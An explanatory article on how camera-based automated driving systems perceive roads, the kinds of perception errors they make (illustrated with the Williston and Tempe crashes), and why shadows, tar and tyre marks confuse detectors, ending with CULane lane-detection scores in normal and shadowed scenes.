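# Camera Perception Failures in Automated Driving and How New Ones Are Detected After Software Updates

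## How a camera-based driving system sees the road

Automated driving systems use software to interpret sensor data and to steer, accelerate and brake a car. In many of these systems, cameras are the main sensor. The *perception* software turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its obstacles, and the *planner* uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. If the description is wrong, a planner that works as designed can still brake for an object that does not exist or fail to slow down for a real one. Manufacturers regularly update this software over the air in cars that people already own. An update may fix some errors and introduce others, so engineers have to check for new errors each time.

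Even brief errors matter because the car is moving fast. At 100 km/h, it travels about 28 metres during a one-second misperception. A camera that takes 30 images a second records one every 93 centimetres at that speed.

Whether anyone can step in during those 28 metres depends on the kind of system. A *driver-assistance system* steers and brakes but requires a human to supervise, while a *driverless system* drives without a human supervising from the driver's seat. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US road-safety regulator, says that FSD relies exclusively on cameras and that about 2.4 million cars are equipped with it. Waymo's taxis, which carry cameras, radar and laser sensors, are driverless. Tesla's Cybercab is also driverless. It entered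 commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. An FSD driver who notices needless braking can press the accelerator, but a Cybercab passenger can't, so the software has to detect the error.

### From light to a planned path

A camera's lens focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of tiny light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light for the length of the exposure. If the exposure is too long, a bright sky and the pale truck in front of it both come out as the same white. If it is too short, everything under a bridge comes out black. Software cannot later recover detail that the sensor did not record.

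Many automotive cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one image with a wider range of brightness. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) points out that this method relies on the light staying the same from one exposure to the next. Flashing lamps change the light between exposures and can degrade the merged image. An image signal processor, which is a chip or part of one, converts the raw sensor readings into the image that perception software receives, adjusting brightness, colour and noise. Changing the processor's settings gives the software a different image of the same road.

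The image then goes to a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called *weights*. Engineers set the weights by training: they run the network on example images, compare its outputs with the answers they want, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. A driving network typically produces several outputs at once. It marks objects with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score, traces lane lines, and outlines the free space the car could move into. It also estimates how far away objects are and how fast they are moving. Later software usually keeps only detections whose score exceeds a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold keeps more real pedestrians who are hard to see, but also more things that only resemble pedestrians.

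Detections from a single image are noisy, so the system links them across successive images, a step called tracking. Stein, Ferencz and Avni describe one version in a patent application. Their system measures the width of the vehicle ahead in each image and smooths it with a Kalman filter, which blends a predicted value with the latest measurement. It then uses the smoothed width to compute the distance to the vehicle. A tracker that gives more weight to past images is better at suppressing a flicker that lasts one image, but slower to respond when a real object appears.

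The next steps are easiest to follow in the older, modular design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out as a sequence. A localisation module locates the car with the help of a map. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses that forecast to plan the car's trajectory, and a control module converts the trajectory into steering, motor and brake commands.

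### How cameras estimate distance

A camera records the direction from which light arrives and nothing about how far the light has travelled. Distance has to be inferred. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, set out two ways to do it from one image. If the real height *H* of an object is known, its height *h* in the image gives the distance *Z*:

*Z = f H / h*

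Here *f* is the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. The other method needs no knowledge of the object. It uses the height *Y* of the camera above the road and the distance *y*, in the image, between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground:

*Z = f Y / y*

This second formula assumes that the road is flat and that the camera's angle is known, and it is sensitive to small errors. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres away meets the road 28 pixels below the horizon, and a car 100 metres away meets it 14 pixels below. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 2 metres for the nearer car and nearly 8 metres for the farther one. If the front of the car carrying the camera dips by 0.2 degrees, the image shifts up by about 3.5 pixels, and the uncorrected formula puts the nearer car at 57 metres.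 Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out bounds of this kind in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* for a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead.

The designers of a neural network do not specify the formula it uses to estimate distance. To find out what one network had learned, van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a research network that estimates depth from single images, by pasting cars into street scenes at different sizes and vertical positions. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, MonoDepth estimated a greater distance, slightly too great. When they shrank the car but kept the point where it touched the road in place, the estimate did not change. The network was relying on position and ignoring size. It also corrected only partly for the tilt of the camera. For each pixel by which the true horizon moved, the horizon in its depth estimate moved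 by about 0.6 pixels. To detect an object, it needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. Its depth estimates showed flat road where a refrigerator and a dog stood, neither of which occurred in the training images. These findings concern one network from 2019, and the numbers do not carry over to current production networks, which use more cameras and many successive images. Such a network could still score well on ordinary test images while relying on a cue its makers did not choose.

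A driving system can estimate distance by comparing several images. Two cameras a known distance apart record a nearby object in slightly different positions, and the size of the shift shows how far away the object is. One moving camera can use the shift between successive images in the same way. Miller notes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla uses both methods, and that the second has an old weakness. The Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns automated in the 1990s needed several images to build up a picture of their surroundings, so it was dangerous when a car suddenly cut into the lane.

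A camera system can estimate the time to a collision without first calculating the distance to the vehicle ahead. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, describes how to compute this time directly from the vehicle's size and position in the image. If a car ahead grows from 50 to 51 pixels wide in a tenth of a second, its distance has shrunk by a factor of 1.02, and at that rate contact is 5 seconds away. Mismeasuring the second width as 52 pixels would halve the estimate to 2.5 seconds, which is a good reason to smooth the width measurements first.

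Radar and lidar directly measure distances and speeds that a camera-based system has to infer from images. Both send out a signal and time its return. Lidar sends laser pulses, and an echo from 50 metres away comes back after about a third of a microsecond, whatever the object looks like. Radar sends radio waves, and the change in their frequency on return gives the closing speed. Neither sensor can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for three-dimensional shape, cameras for signs and signals, and radar for speed and for conditions such as heavy rain and fog. Miller mentions that rain, snow and fog can block lidar pulses and that radar has a coarser resolution. Makers, most notably Waymo and Tesla, disagree about whether a car needs either sensor.

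### Networks trained from images to steering

With a modular design, engineers can trace a failure to the module that caused it. If a car brakes on an empty road, for example, an engineer can check the log for the list of objects that perception passed to the planner. Perception failed if the list includes a pedestrian who was not there, but if the list is correct, the fault is in a later module. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as the main advantage of modular design.

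The modular design also has drawbacks. A mistake in an early stage carries through to later stages. In an example from *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), one misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and that reducing the scene to a list of objects discards information the planner could have used.

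The response is end-to-end training, in which engineers train the whole chain together on the final result, the driving itself. When the output is wrong, the training procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them, including those nearest the camera. In a post that Teslarati reported, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, wrote of his company's network, "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient is the calculated direction in which to adjust a weight. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy also told a conference that Tesla had once preferred a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug".

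A network trained this way does not have to contain a list of objects. It turns the image into a steering command through thousands of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Miller concludes that when such a system brakes "there is no way to be certain why it did so", since it may have detected a pedestrian or reacted to some irrelevant pattern in the image.

The earliest end-to-end driving systems went straight from camera images to steering, but Guan and colleagues show that most influential recent ones keep a structured description of the scene inside. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) explains that some networks learn to produce detections, depth or a map of occupied space as side outputs. Waymo also trains its system end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data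 and outputs explicit objects, which engineers can check against what was on the road.

Side outputs such as the list of objects make failures easier to diagnose, but they may not reveal the cause. The planning part of the network can use the same internal numbers without using the list, so a car might brake for a shadow while the list stays empty. Waymo also runs a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer should stop the car from driving into something, but it seems less suited to catching a needless slowdown, which may not break any limit.

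### What an update can alter

A software update can change one or more stages of the system. New weights may alter the network's response to every image, including images that engineers never meant to affect. New thresholds change which detections the system accepts, and new image processing changes the network's input. A revised tracker may drop a real object sooner or keep a false one longer, and a revised planner may react differently to the same description of the road. The software that schedules work on the car's chips also matters, because the car will have moved by the time a late result arrives.

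One release can change most of these at once. The release notes for FSD version 14.3, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), list a new vision encoder (the part of the network that first processes the images), a changed training stage, a rewritten compiler and runtime, and adjustments to lane position and following distance. Tesla claims the rewrite makes the car react 20% faster, but EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14.3 Arrives With a Rewritten AI Compiler* (2026) notes that Tesla gave no baseline and no third party had verified the figure. An owner who sees a new error after such an update cannot tell which change caused it.

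A *regression* occurs when a new software version fails at something the old version did correctly. Errors the old version also made and failures in features it lacked are not regressions.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an October 2021 software release that could break the communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The video networks on one chip then ran irregularly and sometimes produced negative speeds for other vehicles. Those speeds could trigger false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate function that brakes hard when a collision seems imminent. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes. The fault Tesla identified was in communication and timing, so a test that only scored the networks on stored images would probably have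 missed it.

New weights can make a car drive worse even when perception is as good as before. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained two perception networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. The networks mapped their surroundings about equally well, scoring 0.586 and 0.593 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct map. But when the researchers replaced one with the other and left the driving policy, the part that chooses the car's actions, unchanged, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. Both networks had captured much the same information, but they encoded it in different internal numbers, and the policy had been trained with only one of the encodings. A simple linear conversion between the two brought the score back to 96.

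The test covered a single simulated manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, and used lidar as well as cameras. A maker would also normally retrain the policy, or at least retest it, before shipping such a change. The fall is still hard to dismiss, because both networks would have passed a check of perception alone.

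## The kinds of perception error

A software update can change which errors a perception system makes without changing its overall score. A new version might miss fewer distant cars but misplace more lane lines. To compare two versions, engineers need names for the different kinds of error.

### What can be wrong in the description

A *missed object*, or false negative, is a real road user or obstacle that the description leaves out. In 2016, a Tesla near Williston, Florida, drove under a semitrailer that its software had not detected. A *false positive* is the opposite error, an object in the description that does not exist. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) calls this a ghost obstacle. Drivers mostly notice false positives as unexpected braking. Uber was worried enough about them to make its test cars wait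 a second before emergency braking, and that delay contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

In a *wrong class* error, the software detects an object but mislabels it. In Tempe, the system first labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. How much a wrong label matters depends on the pair of classes. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) note in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that mistaking a tree for a pole may have no consequences, while mistaking a person for a pole may be critical. The direction also matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child.

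The software can also detect and label an object correctly but get its position, size, heading or speed wrong. The negative speeds in Tesla's October 2021 fault were errors of this kind. If the software's estimate of a waiting car's heading is off by 30 degrees, the planner may predict that the car will pull out.

A *misplaced lane or road edge* means the system puts the boundary of the drivable road in the wrong place. The car may then follow the wrong path, even if the system detects every object on the road correctly. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla under partial driving automation left its lane and hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs the energy of an impact. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is the official report on the crash. A car that relies on a map can make a similar error if it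 misjudges its own location, because it then misplaces every mapped lane relative to itself.

With a *misread signal or sign*, the software detects the object but gets its meaning wrong, such as reading a red light as green. Antonante and colleagues simulated this error with other traffic approaching. The car may track all the traffic perfectly and still drive into its path.

Finally, the software can lose an object or change its class from one image to the next. Checking each image separately may not reveal such an error, because the error is in how the software connects the images.

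### Williston: a truck that the software did not detect

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston. The driver had switched on Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, and set the speed to 74 mph (119 km/h). An oncoming truck turned left across the highway. The car passed under the semitrailer without braking, and the driver died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's stored data and found no record that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot therefore did not slow the car, the collision warning gave no alert, and AEB did not activate. The cruise control had detected vehicles ahead seven times on the same trip, so it was neither switched off nor completely broken.

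Tesla's often-repeated explanation for the crash is that the camera could not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. This is possible but not established. NTSB had no images to test it with, because none of the pictures it recovered from the car's camera related to the crash. Investigators did establish that the weather was clear and that the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told them that glare was not a problem. Even without glare, though, a pale trailer can have little contrast with the sky behind it.

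The trade magazine article *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* (ISHN) reports that NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. NTSB also criticised a design that let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. NTSB gave a very similar probable cause for a later crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla went under a semitrailer.

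### Tempe: a pedestrian who kept changing class

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the Tempe crash, which left a much better record of what the software was doing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

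The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 110 metres away. NTSB reconstructed what the system made of her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
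| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two rules in the software explain this sequence. The software predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. Each time it reclassified someone walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated them as a new object with no history and expected them to stay put or to drive along the next lane.

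When the system placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. The car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) and needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², but she was about 22 metres away. The system then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had specified to guard against false alarms. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

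The NTSB concluded that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, because its design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. However, the software could predict that a person away from a crosswalk would cross the road if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB also found that an inadequate safety culture at Uber had contributed to the prolonged distraction of the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show at the time.

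The NTSB did not attribute the crash to a camera failure. All the classes in the table came from radar or lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. A camera-only car could still have the same fault, because it arose in the software that links detections over time, which a camera-only car also needs.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result comes from Uber itself and covers only the case it had most reason to fix, so it doesn't show whether the new version does worse in other situations.

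Volvo simulated how the car would have behaved with its factory-installed AEB, which had been inactive because it was incompatible with Uber's system. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out perception errors.

### Failures with no broken part

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Car makers' older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty electronics but was not written for a system that works as designed and still does something dangerous. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers that problem under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF.

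ISO 21448 attributes such a failure to a *functional insufficiency* combined with a *triggering condition*. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes the weakness and leads to hazardous behaviour. Every car in a fleet can have the same weakness with no visible effect until such a circumstance occurs.

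The Tempe crash fits these terms, although the NTSB did not use them in its analysis. The insufficiency was a design that discarded an object's history and did not allow for jaywalkers. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Shadows and low sun can also be triggering conditions for a camera system. Tesla's October 2021 fault, by contrast, was a malfunction in which communication between two chips broke down.

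A car can check its own hardware and report a dead camera or a lost connection, but these checks may not detect that an update's new network weights have made the software worse at recognising a particular kind of truck. A shadow that was harmless under the old version can become a triggering condition under the new one, even though neither the road nor the hardware has changed.

### When an error becomes dangerous

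Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give these ideas a mathematical form. They represent a perception task as a function *T*, which assigns to every sensor input *x* the correct description *T(x)*. The actual software is another function, *C*. A *misperception* is any frame, meaning one input and its output, for which

*C(x) ≠ T(x)*

In a test, ground truth stands in for *T(x)*. The definition is deliberately strict, so both a car placed slightly too far to the left and a missed pedestrian count as errors.

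Most misperceptions do no harm. Salay and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle, or reporting one that is not there, may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away. They therefore define a *misperception pattern* as a set of drives that all contain a specified kind of misperception, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. They pair a pattern with a driving situation in which it would cause a dangerous action. For a car waiting to turn left, for example, the pattern consists of the sequences of errors that would make it turn in front of an oncoming vehicle.

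One study considered a car with a lidar-based detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Calculations and simulations showed that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking could cause a crash. That is about five frames at ten frames a second. The tracker kept an object in memory until the detector had missed it nine times in a row, so the detector had to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash was possible. Neither a single missed frame nor two separate runs of nine was enough to cause a crash.

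To estimate the risk, the researchers multiplied three probabilities:

*P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)*

The detector missed a car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. After adding a margin for sampling error, the researchers calculated how often 14 misses would accumulate during one approach. Their final upper bound on the crash rate was one crash in about 126 hours of driving, which is far too many for a real car. But it is a cautious bound from a small demonstration, and almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes. The detector did no worse in those scenes, but there were so few frames that the researchers had to allow for a much higher miss rate.

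The calculation can also err in the other direction, because it treats each miss as independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. Fourteen misses in a row would then take only 1.4 seconds. This case seems more worrying, since a new software version that has trouble with one type of vehicle would fail this way.

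### Errors that affect the planned path

Whether an error matters depends on more than distance. A missed car 15 metres away may be harmless if it is parked on a side street, while one 60 metres away may be about to cross the automated vehicle's path. Antonante and colleagues therefore ask how much an error raises the risk of the path the planner has chosen.

Their method starts once some other software has detected a perception failure. It compares the scene as the car perceived it with a plausible corrected version, such as the same scene with a missing vehicle put back. For both scenes it predicts many possible movements of the surrounding traffic and calculates how risky the planned path would be. If *A* is the risk in the perceived scene and *B* the risk in the corrected one, the method estimates

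*P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)*

where *θ* is a threshold near the top of the range of risks in the perceived scene. In words, this is the probability that the path is dangerous although it looks acceptable to the car. The method raises an alarm if it is sufficiently confident that the probability exceeds 0.9.

One study inserted perception errors into 100 hand-designed test scenarios in nuPlan, a public set of recorded drives with a simulator. In 35 scenarios the car missed an obstacle, and in 30 it detected a ghost obstacle, one that wasn't there. In another 30 it perceived the wrong heading, speed or size for an object, or the wrong colour for a traffic light, and in the last 5 it misjudged its own location. Some of the missing and ghost obstacles lasted for the whole 20-second scenario, while others came and went.

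Of the 100 scenarios, 24 ended in a collision. In its best setting, the method raised an alarm in 22 of those and gave 5 false alarms in the other 76. On average, the alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of collisions that were preceded by an alarm, was 0.86 out of 1. Two existing methods scored 0.43 and 0.39. The lower-scoring one assumed that other road users might try to collide with the car, and it raised an alarm in about 94 of the 100 scenarios, so a car that made an emergency manoeuvre at every alarm would be close to unusable.

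These results probably overstate how well the method would perform in a real car. The researchers built the corrected scenes by adding small random errors to the true positions and speeds, so the method was given almost exactly what the car had got wrong. In a real car, other software would have to work that out first. The paper's main example is a radar that detects an obstacle the camera has missed. A camera-only car has no radar to check its cameras against, and would have to rely on inconsistencies between images or between cameras. The figure of 24 collisions also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, and does not measure how often perception errors cause crashes on the road.

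### What a single accuracy score hides

Suppose an old and a new version of a detector process the same recording, which contains 1,000 labelled appearances of cars. Each version misses 50 of them, so both have a detection rate of 95%. The old version misses 50 different cars far down the road, for one frame each, and the tracker fills every gap. The new version detects all of those cars but misses one stopped car directly ahead for 50 frames in a row. At ten frames a second, the miss lasts five seconds, during which a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 55 metres. A car using the new version could therefore hit the stopped car, even though the detection rate has not changed.

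More elaborate scores can have the same problem. Researchers commonly rate detectors by mean average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, averaged over the classes. Mori and colleagues observe that such measures do not reflect how serious a particular confusion is, so mistaking a person for a pole lowers the score no more than any other wrong label.

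Salay and colleagues propose many narrower scores instead. Each counts one hazardous kind of error in one driving situation under one condition, such as a crowded scene. For the stopped car, the score counts only the frames in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead. Someone has to decide in advance which situations and conditions to include, which is a lot of work, and they may leave out the one that matters. But once the test sets exist, engineers can reuse them for every retrained version and recalculate only the error rates.

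## Why shadows are mistaken for obstacles and road edges

A shadow on the road is really there, and the camera records it correctly. The error comes afterwards, when perception software has to work out why that part of the road is dark. A camera measures only how much light reaches it from each point. For a matt surface such as asphalt, that amount is roughly

*I = R × L*

where *L* is the illumination, meaning the light that falls on the surface, and *R* is the reflectance, the share of that light the surface sends back. A pixel gives *I* alone, and endless pairs of *R* and *L* produce the same *I*.

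No single brightness threshold can pick out white paint or fresh tar in a partly shaded image, because shade can make different surfaces equally bright. For example, suppose full sun supplies 100 units of light. Fresh tar that reflects 6% sends back 6 units, and so does old asphalt that reflects 12% if a tree blocks half the light. A lane line that reflects 50% sends back 12 units in shade that receives 24 units, as much as the old asphalt does in full sun.

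Comparing neighbouring pixels helps because, inside the shade, the line and the asphalt next to it receive the same light, so the line is still about four times as bright. But at the border of the shadow, the light itself changes by a factor of four. An edge with that ratio could be paint beside asphalt or sunlit asphalt beside shaded asphalt, and the software needs another cue to tell them apart.

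### Cues that separate shade from dark material

Colour can help distinguish a shadow from a dark material such as tar. Direct sunlight is yellower than light from a blue sky. A shaded patch of road loses the sunlight but keeps much of the skylight, so it turns bluer as well as darker. If a shadow cuts red light to 10% of its former level and blue light to 30%, the ratio of blue to red triples, whereas tar dims both colours by about the same factor. This cue is weak wherever the light in the shade does not come from open sky. Leaves tint it green, and much of the light under an overpass has bounced off concrete. The image signal processor also rebalances colours, and sensor noise can hide small colour differences in the darkest parts of an image.

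Texture is often a more reliable cue at close range. A shadow darkens the road without covering it, so cracks, grain and lane paint continue across its edge, whereas a cardboard box hides them. The camera can't resolve this texture if the exposure leaves the shade black or the road is too far away. Texture also doesn't separate a shadow from a thin tyre mark, because the grain of the asphalt shows through both.

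Motion is of limited help in telling shadows from real objects and road markings. Over a few seconds, a pole's shadow stays in place on the road, so in the camera image it moves towards the car just as a painted line or a strip of tar would. A moving truck's shadow travels along the road like a real vehicle. Motion is more useful over hours, because the pole's shadow shifts with the sun while the tar stays in place. A single drive past is too short to show this change, but a map built from many drives could.

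The best cue for obstacles is parallax, the way points at different heights and distances shift by different amounts as the camera moves. The camera in the earlier distance example is 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In its image, the top edge of a box half a metre high and 30 metres away appears 30 pixels below the horizon, as does a flat mark on the road 46.7 metres away. After the car moves forward 5 metres, the top of the box is 36 pixels below the horizon and the mark is 33.6 pixels below it. At 100 km/h, the car travels those 5 metres in 0.18 seconds, or about five images at 30 a second.

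A difference of 2.4 pixels is usable, but the difference shrinks quickly as objects get lower or farther away. For something 15 centimetres high at 60 metres, the difference over the same 5 metres of travel is about 0.2 pixels. The software also has to correct for the car's own pitching, which can shift the image by more than either difference. Parallax cannot distinguish a lane line from a shadow edge or a tar strip, because all of them are flat.

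### How soft a shadow's edge is

Shadows often have soft edges because the sun is a disc rather than a point. Seen from the road, it spans about half a degree (0.0093 radians). Near the border of a shadow, the object casting it hides only part of the disc, so the light fades gradually.

The width of this blur follows from the geometry. If an object is at height *h* and the sun is at an angle *α* above the horizon, light travels a distance *h* / sin *α* from the object to the road. Over that distance the edge spreads by 0.0093 *h* / sin *α*, measured at right angles to the light. Because the light meets the road at a slant, the blur stretches by another factor of 1 / sin *α* along the sun's direction:

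*w = 0.0093 h / sin² α*

For a branch 6 metres up with the sun at 30 degrees, the light travels 12 metres and the edge spreads by about 11 centimetres. On the road, along the sun's direction, that becomes about 22 centimetres. Other cases differ widely:

| What casts the shadow | Height | Sun's angle | Width of the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 6 m | 10° | 185 cm |
| Branch | 6 m | 30° | 22 cm |
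| Branch | 6 m | 60° | 7 cm |
| Underside of an overpass | 5 m | 60° | 6 cm |
| Top of a guard rail | 0.8 m | 30° | 3 cm |
| Kerb | 0.15 m | 30° | 0.6 cm |

A rule that soft edges are shadows and sharp edges are objects would therefore fail for guard rails and kerbs, whose shadows have edges nearly as sharp as those of painted lines. It would also fail at a distance when the sun is straight ahead or behind, because the branch's 22-centimetre blur then runs along the lane. The blur covers about three pixels at 10 metres but a third of a pixel at 30 metres, where it looks sharp. When the sun is to the side, the blur runs across the lane and covers about seven pixels at 30 metres. The same tree's shadow can therefore look soft on one stretch of road and sharp after a bend.

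The sun's width also explains the bright spots under trees. A small gap between leaves 6 metres up projects an image of the sun onto the road, an oval about 11 centimetres wide and 22 centimetres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Lane lines are commonly 10 to 15 centimetres wide. So tree shade produces pale patches about as wide as a lane line on a dark background, as well as dark shapes that might be mistaken for obstacles.

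### What a trained detector learns to look for

A neural network learns these cues during training, which keeps whatever features reduce the error on the training images. Darkness is a useful feature because, in daylight, nearly every car has a dark strip under it where the body blocks the light. MonoDepth, the network that van Dijk and de Croon tested, detected an object only if there was a strong edge where it met the ground, and a shadow can supply that edge.

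If a training set contains 10,000 dark, straight-edged shapes in the lane ahead, of which 9,800 belong to vehicles and 200 are shadows, a network that treats every such shape as a vehicle is right 98% of the time. Training still penalizes the 200 errors, but the network may correct them by relying on details peculiar to those images rather than by learning to use colour or parallax. On a tree-lined road early in the morning, most of the dark shapes may be shadows, and treating them all as vehicles would then be wrong most of the time.

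Lane detectors can also mistake long, smooth shadows for lane lines. *GFSR* (2026) describes a common design in which the detector starts with a set of template lines, each with a starting point and an angle. It then shifts the points on each template sideways until the line fits the image. This works well because lane lines are thin, long and regular. The shadow of a guard rail has the same features, and it may fit a template better than a worn lane line with gaps.

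*GFSR* points out that many earlier lane detectors train the confidence score to indicate whether a lane is present, without checking how accurately the line is placed. Such a detector could therefore give a high score to a line it has placed on a shadow edge half a metre from the paint.

### Overpasses, trees, tar and tyre marks

An overpass casts a broad dark band across every lane, with fairly sharp edges when the sun is high. If the camera is exposed for the sunlit road, the band appears nearly black, with no texture to show that the road continues. A pole casts a long stripe that is sharp at the base and softer towards the tip. The stripe might be mistaken for a bar or a kerb where it crosses the lane, and it resembles a road edge where it runs along the lane.

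*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) groups shadows with other things that resemble lane markings, including cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails. It notes that both the shadows of wires and the light gaps between those shadows can be misread as lane lines. It also notes that shadows cover large areas at twilight and have sharp edges at midday, which agrees with the formula above.

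Tar seals and tyre marks pose much the same problem for a camera system as shadows do. Tar seals follow cracks and joints, which often run along the lane for long distances. Tyre marks curve out of the lane as a lane boundary does at an exit. Both are real changes in reflectance, so a system that removed shadows perfectly would still have to recognise these marks as harmless.

Owners describe errors of this kind, though their accounts are much weaker evidence than a controlled test. Aregay collected several accounts from Tesla Cybertruck drivers for Torque News. One driver said his truck had twice swerved on the highway, once at 72 mph (116 km/h), apparently to avoid a white arrow painted on the road. Another described a truck that dodged about on a highway with tar-filled cracks, and a third said a tyre burnout mark had made his truck brake hard several times, both with FSD on and with it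 off. A reader commented in March 2026 that a Model Y had swerved away from black skid marks.

None of these drivers could see what the software had detected, so they were inferring that the mark on the road was the cause. More informatively, one driver said their truck swerved around a painted cyclist symbol in the morning but not later in the day. The paint had not changed, so the light is an obvious possible cause, although traffic, speed or the truck's position in the lane might also have differed. The arrow and the cyclist symbol also suggest that a flat mark need not be dark to cause problems.

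### How much worse lane detection is in shadow

The best-known public measurements come from CULane, a set of road images that *Spatial As Deep* (2017) introduced. The researchers recorded more than 55 hours of video in Beijing, took 133,235 images from it and marked the lanes by hand. They set aside 34,680 images for testing and sorted them into one normal category and eight difficult ones, including shadow, night, crowded roads and roads with no visible lines.

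The benchmark scores a detector by drawing every predicted and every true lane line as a strip 30 pixels wide. A prediction counts as correct if its strip and a true line's strip share more than half of the area they cover together. The benchmark calculates an F1 score from these matches, and the table gives this score out of 100 for four methods. The first three rows come from *DiffusionLane* (2025), and the DLNet scores come from a comparison in *GFSR*.

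| Method | Year | Normal | Shadow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 2017 | 90.60 | 66.90 | 23.70 |
| LaneATT | 2020 | 91.74 | 76.31 | 15.43 |
| DiffusionLane | 2025 | 94.15 | 83.80 | 10.35 |
| DLNet | By 2026 | 94.10 | 83.97 | 10.13 |

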